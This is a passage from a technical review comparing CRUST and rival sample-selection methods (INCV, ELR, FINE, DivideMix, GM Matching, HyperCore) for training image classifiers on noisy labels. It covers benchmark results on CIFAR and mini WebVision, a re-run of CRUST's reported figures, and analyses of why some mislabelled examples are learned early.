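A wrong label can also fit the image so well that its gradient is no different from a correctly labelled example's. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied wrong labels that a network learns early in training. One of their examples is an image labelled "ship" that shows an aeroplane above a large expanse of sea.

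They corrupted 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels with instance-dependent noise and recorded when a network first predicted each given label in two successive epochs. They sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000 by how early the network learned them, and trained new networks on the 30,000 clean images plus one group. About 12% of the labels in each training set were wrong, but the networks trained with the earliest group did clearly worse on test images than those trained with later groups. A network first trained on only the clean images also learned the earliest group fastest, so these wrong labels are easy to learn even for a network that has already learned the correct patterns.

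To find out why, Yuan and colleagues measured distances between image representations just before the last layer, using CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. Of the mislabelled images learned early, 53.8% were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class, compared with only 5.4% of the other mislabelled images.

Although CRUST compares gradients rather than features, it can't separate some mislabelled images from correct ones, because the last-layer gradient is g = p − y. If the network gives an aeroplane labelled "ship" an 80% probability of being a ship, the aeroplane has the same gradient as a real ship with the same prediction. CRUST puts both in the ship group at a distance of zero, so it has no way to prefer the real ship as a medoid. If it does choose the real ship, the aeroplane adds to its weight. These errors do not scatter, and they do the most damage. A purity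 of 95% could therefore be less reassuring than it sounds if the remaining 5% are mostly errors of this kind. They should be rare under symmetric noise, because a random label is seldom plausible for the image.

To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues check the early choices with the network from later in training, when it is beginning to overfit. They remove an image if the later network confidently assigns it to a class other than its label and small changes to the image barely affect the loss. CRUST may also drop a mislabeled image later, because it selects again every epoch. But until the network's prediction for that image changes, CRUST keeps training on the wrong label, which makes the change less likely.

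Systematic errors of this kind are also likely when the labels come from another model. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied which of a weak model's mistakes a stronger model can correct when it trains on the weak model's labels. Their argument is related to the projection in CRUST's proof, but it uses the principal components of the two models' internal representations, which are the directions along which those representations vary most. From these components they define a space that roughly captures what the strong model can learn and the weak one cannot. The larger the projection of the labels onto this space, the further the strong model falls short of what it could have achieved with correct labels. They also show that the strong model can correct certain errors even if it overfits the weak model's labels.

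## How CRUST compares with its rivals on noisy image data

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues compared CRUST with eight other methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. The researchers added symmetric noise at 20%, 50% or 80%, or asymmetric noise at 40%, but did not test 80% noise on CIFAR-100. In each of the seven settings, they trained ResNet-32 for 120 epochs on coresets of half the data and averaged the test accuracy over five runs.

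CRUST came first in all seven comparisons. The strongest rival overall was INCV, from *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*. INCV uses cross-validation to look for subsets with fewer wrong labels, then trains on them with Co-teaching, in which two networks select small-loss examples for each other. CRUST led INCV by about three points on average. The gap was widest on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, where CRUST scored 58.3% and INCV 52.3%. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, CRUST led INCV by five points, but the best rival there was Co-teaching alone, which CRUST beat by 1.2 points.

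The test on real labelling errors used mini WebVision, which has 66,000 images from Google in 50 classes. In the full WebVision dataset, the share of wrong labels ranges from 0.5% to 88% per class. The test used a larger network, InceptionResNet-v2, trained for 90 epochs, again on half-size coresets. CRUST reached 72.40% accuracy and INCV 65.24%. On test images from ImageNet, CRUST reached 67.36% and INCV 61.60%.

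### Selection or mixup?

CRUST combines selection with mixup, so its lead could come from either. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues compared four versions on CIFAR-10, with or without mixup and with images grouped by given label or by predicted class. The complete method scored 91.12% with 20% noise and 86.27% with 50%, compared with 90.21% and 84.92% for the weakest version.

They concluded that selection alone beats INCV. The evidence for this is limited at 50% noise, where the weakest version leads INCV by 0.1 points and INCV's own runs vary by 0.3. All four versions select a coreset, so the comparison cannot show how well mixup would do on the whole dataset.

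Xue and colleagues later tested mixup alone. On CIFAR-10, it scored 89.7% with 20% noise and 84.5% with 50%, about the same as INCV. On mini WebVision, it scored 71.38%, a point below CRUST, and on the ImageNet test images it scored a point above. The comparison is not exact, because they trained for longer than Mirzasoleiman and colleagues had and used a different learning rate. But most of CRUST's seven-point lead over INCV on web images may not come from how it selects examples.

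### Coreset size and the 40% ceiling

With half of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, coresets with 50% of the data gave better test accuracy than those with 30% or 70%. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues think the smallest coreset had too few images to represent the information space well. The largest had to include wrong labels, which the network eventually learned.

The best size in this experiment was equal to the share of clean labels, but they kept it at 50% for the other noise levels too. With 20% noise, 40,000 images have correct labels and the coreset holds 25,000, so each epoch leaves out at least 15,000 good examples. With 80% noise the problem is the opposite. If r is the share of wrong labels in the dataset and s is the size of the coreset as a share of the data, then

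purity ≤ (1 − r) / s

With r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the limit is 40%, however good the selection is.

Selection can still help when only 20% of the labels are correct. In the full dataset, each of the nine wrong classes accounts for about 9% of a class's images, so the correct label is roughly twice as common as any particular wrong one. In the best possible half-size coreset, 40% of the labels are correct and each wrong class accounts for about 7%, so the correct label is six times as common. A coreset of a fifth of the data could in principle contain only correct labels, but Mirzasoleiman and colleagues reported results for different coreset sizes only at 50% noise.

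### The 2022 re-run

Xue and colleagues, including Mirzasoleiman, reran CRUST from its public code. They used ResNet-32 and half-size coresets, as in the 2020 paper, and averaged three runs. They also tested ELR, Liu and colleagues' method, which holds the network to its early predictions. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Data and noise | INCV | CRUST, 2020 | CRUST, re-run | Mixup alone | ELR |
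|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 89.7 | 91.1 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 84.8 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 52.3 | 58.3 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 86.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 60.2 | 65.2 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 53.1 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
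| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | – | – | 18.5 | 15.1 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 50.7 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 59.7 |

CRUST's score fell by more than 24 points on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise and by 12 points with asymmetric noise, but rose slightly with 50% noise. Oddly, it scored higher with 50% noise than with 20%. Xue and colleagues do not explain these changes in the main text or the appendices. The code page from Mirzasoleiman and colleagues gives one example command and no settings for particular noise levels.

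On the re-run scores, CRUST beats INCV in four of the seven settings they share. Mixup alone beats CRUST in five of eight settings, even though CRUST includes a form of mixup. So in those five, selecting half the images seems to have hurt more than it helped. ELR beats CRUST in seven of eight.

The re-run does not show which scores are typical. Wang and Plummer report 89.4% for CRUST on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, which is close to the 2020 figure and well above the re-run's 76.7%, although the version they describe groups images by given label. The 2020 claims look solid at 50% symmetric noise but doubtful at 80%, where CRUST's lead over INCV had been largest.

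### CRUST without mixup

The best evidence for CRUST's selection step on its own comes from a paper on a competing method, *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). Kim, Ko and colleagues ran the public CRUST code with mixup switched off so that they could compare selection methods alone. They trained ResNet-34 three times per setting and used a tenth of the training data to choose the best model from each run.

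Their own method, FINE, uses the network's internal features instead of gradients. It finds the main direction of the features among all images with the same given label. Images whose features align well with this direction probably have correct labels. FINE fits two overlapping bell curves to the alignment scores, one for clean images and one for mislabelled ones, and keeps the images that are more likely clean than mislabelled. The data determine how many images are kept, so users don't need to know the noise rate.

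| Data and noise | Ordinary training | CRUST without mixup | FINE | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 78.2 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0 | 82.4 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.7 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 42.5 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 59.1 |
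| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 18.1 | 21.7 | 25.6 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.7 | 56.1 | 61.7 | 73.3 |

CRUST's selection clearly improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, it added almost 20 points to ordinary training without mixup. The exception is asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where CRUST scored below ordinary training. Even that result is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues report 80.1% for ordinary training in an appendix and 85.0% in their main results.

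FINE beat CRUST in all eight settings. The gap was widest with asymmetric noise, at seven points on CIFAR-10 and almost six on CIFAR-100. This fits the earlier argument that wrong labels can form their own gradient cluster when they all point to the same class.

These scores are not comparable with those from ResNet-32, especially at 80% noise. Co-teaching scored 16.2% on CIFAR-10 at that level in the 2020 experiments but 66.3% here, slightly more than CRUST. ResNet-34 has 46 times as many parameters as ResNet-32, and the noise may also have been milder. Kim and colleagues describe symmetric noise as "injecting uniform randomness into a fraction of labels". If a random label can match the original, 80% noise on ten classes leaves 72% of the labels wrong, and the highest possible share of correct labels in a half-size coreset rises from 40% to 56%.

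### Keeping every image

A photograph with a wrong label can still be useful for training. When CRUST leaves out an example, it discards the photograph along with the label, whereas ELR keeps the photograph and uses the network's earlier predictions to counteract the label. In both sets of experiments, CRUST beat ELR only on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise.

DivideMix selects images that probably have correct labels, but still trains on all the images. It trains two networks, and each sorts the images for the other by fitting two bell curves to the losses. DivideMix keeps the labels that are probably correct, with partial corrections. It replaces the other labels with ones that the two networks predict together, a technique from semi-supervised learning.

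After the last epoch, DivideMix had 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, 92.1% on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, and 59.6% on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise. Kim and colleagues took these figures from the original DivideMix paper and used separate training set-ups for DivideMix and CRUST. They also cite DivideMix as a model for their definition of noise, so the warning about 80% noise applies here too. CRUST without mixup scored 64.8% on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, but for these reasons DivideMix's 28-point lead does not measure the difference in method alone.

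Mini WebVision's label errors are already in the data, so comparisons on it don't depend on how the noise is defined. DivideMix scored 77.32%, ELR 76.26%, FINE 75.24% and CRUST 72.40%. Training details differ between these results, but the ranking matches the CIFAR experiments.

Good selection also helps methods that keep all the data. When Kim and colleagues replaced DivideMix's loss-based sorting with FINE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise rose from 75.4% to 89.6%. The change made little difference at lower noise levels.

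### Contrastive pretraining

A network can also learn features before it sees any labels. Xue and colleagues pretrained ResNet-32 for 1,000 epochs with SimCLR, a common form of contrastive pretraining, then trained the whole network on the noisy labels. With no other protection, it reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, higher than any method they tested without pretraining, including ELR.

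To find the reason, they examined the Jacobian on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Pretraining barely changed how well the clean labels aligned with the largest singular directions, but it made the small singular values much smaller, which delays the learning of wrong labels.

Pretraining raised CRUST's score at 80% noise from 33.8% to 77.9%, about the same as ELR's 77.7% after the same pretraining. But Xue and colleagues also changed CRUST for extreme noise. They first trained the pretrained network on the noisy labels for about 20 epochs, then replaced the labels of a random half of the images with the network's predictions.

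Relabelling can raise the 40% ceiling on the share of correct labels in a half-size coreset, because that ceiling depends on how many labels are wrong when selection begins. Suppose predictions replace half of the labels and are 72% correct, like those of the pretrained network on test images. If the other half remain 20% correct, 46% of all labels are correct, and a half-size coreset could be up to 92% clean. The 44-point gain therefore reflects pretraining, relabelling and selection together, and Xue and colleagues did not report the effect of relabelling separately.

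Adding CRUST to pretraining raised accuracy in five of the eight settings, but on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise it lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 34.8%. Switching from ResNet-32 to ResNet-34 had a larger effect. With pretraining and mixup, the switch raised accuracy at 80% noise from 74.8% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 30.3% to 69.4% on CIFAR-100.

### Newer selection methods

*Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025) argues that many selection methods break down on corrupted data because they rely on averages. Many methods score an image by its distance from the average of its class in some feature space, and a single extreme point can move that average anywhere. If nine points are at 0 and a tenth is at 1,000, the average is 100, far from all of them. Methods that favour difficult examples may then choose corrupted ones,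 and methods that favour typical examples lose rare but correct ones.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. In the example, the median stays at 0. In general, corrupt points can move it only a limited distance as long as they make up fewer than half of the points. Their method adds images one at a time so that the average of the selected images approaches this median.

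CRUST is less exposed to this problem than methods based on averages. Like the geometric median, a medoid minimises total distance, and a last-layer gradient is never longer than √2, so the gradient of a mislabelled image cannot lie arbitrarily far from the others. But CRUST picks thousands of centres instead of one, and a mislabelled image can be among them, as in the five-image example.

Acharya and colleagues report that their method, GM Matching, often beats existing ones by more than 10% when corruption is heavy and the subset is small. Their illustration with artificial data compares it with random selection and four simple rules, but not with CRUST. Their label-noise experiments also give it an advantage that CRUST does not have, because the features came from a ResNet-50 that they had trained on clean versions of the same datasets, according to their conference slides, *Geometric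 Median (GM) Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025).

In *HyperCore*, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) tested CRUST's predecessor, CRAIG, but not CRUST itself. They gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and trained a new ResNet-18 on each selected subset. With half of the data, CRAIG's accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 94.3% when all labels were correct. Training on the full noisy dataset gave 90.8%, so selecting with CRAIG lowered accuracy. Unlike CRAIG, CRUST groups images by prediction, selects again every epoch and uses mixup, and these differences could help. But the result suggests that gradient medoids alone offer little protection against wrong labels.

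HyperCore scored 92.6% with the same amount of data. For each class, it trains a small network to place images labelled as that class near a central point and all other images further away. It then chooses the cut-off distance that maximises the share of the class's labelled images that fall within it minus the share of other images that do.

Like FINE, HyperCore can set the size of the subset automatically. When it did so with 10% of the labels wrong, it removed 16.4% of the images, and accuracy was 94.8%. With 40% of the labels wrong, it removed 50.5%, and accuracy was 86.9%, three points higher than with training on all the images. That means it must have removed more than a sixth of the clean images, even if it also removed every mislabeled one.
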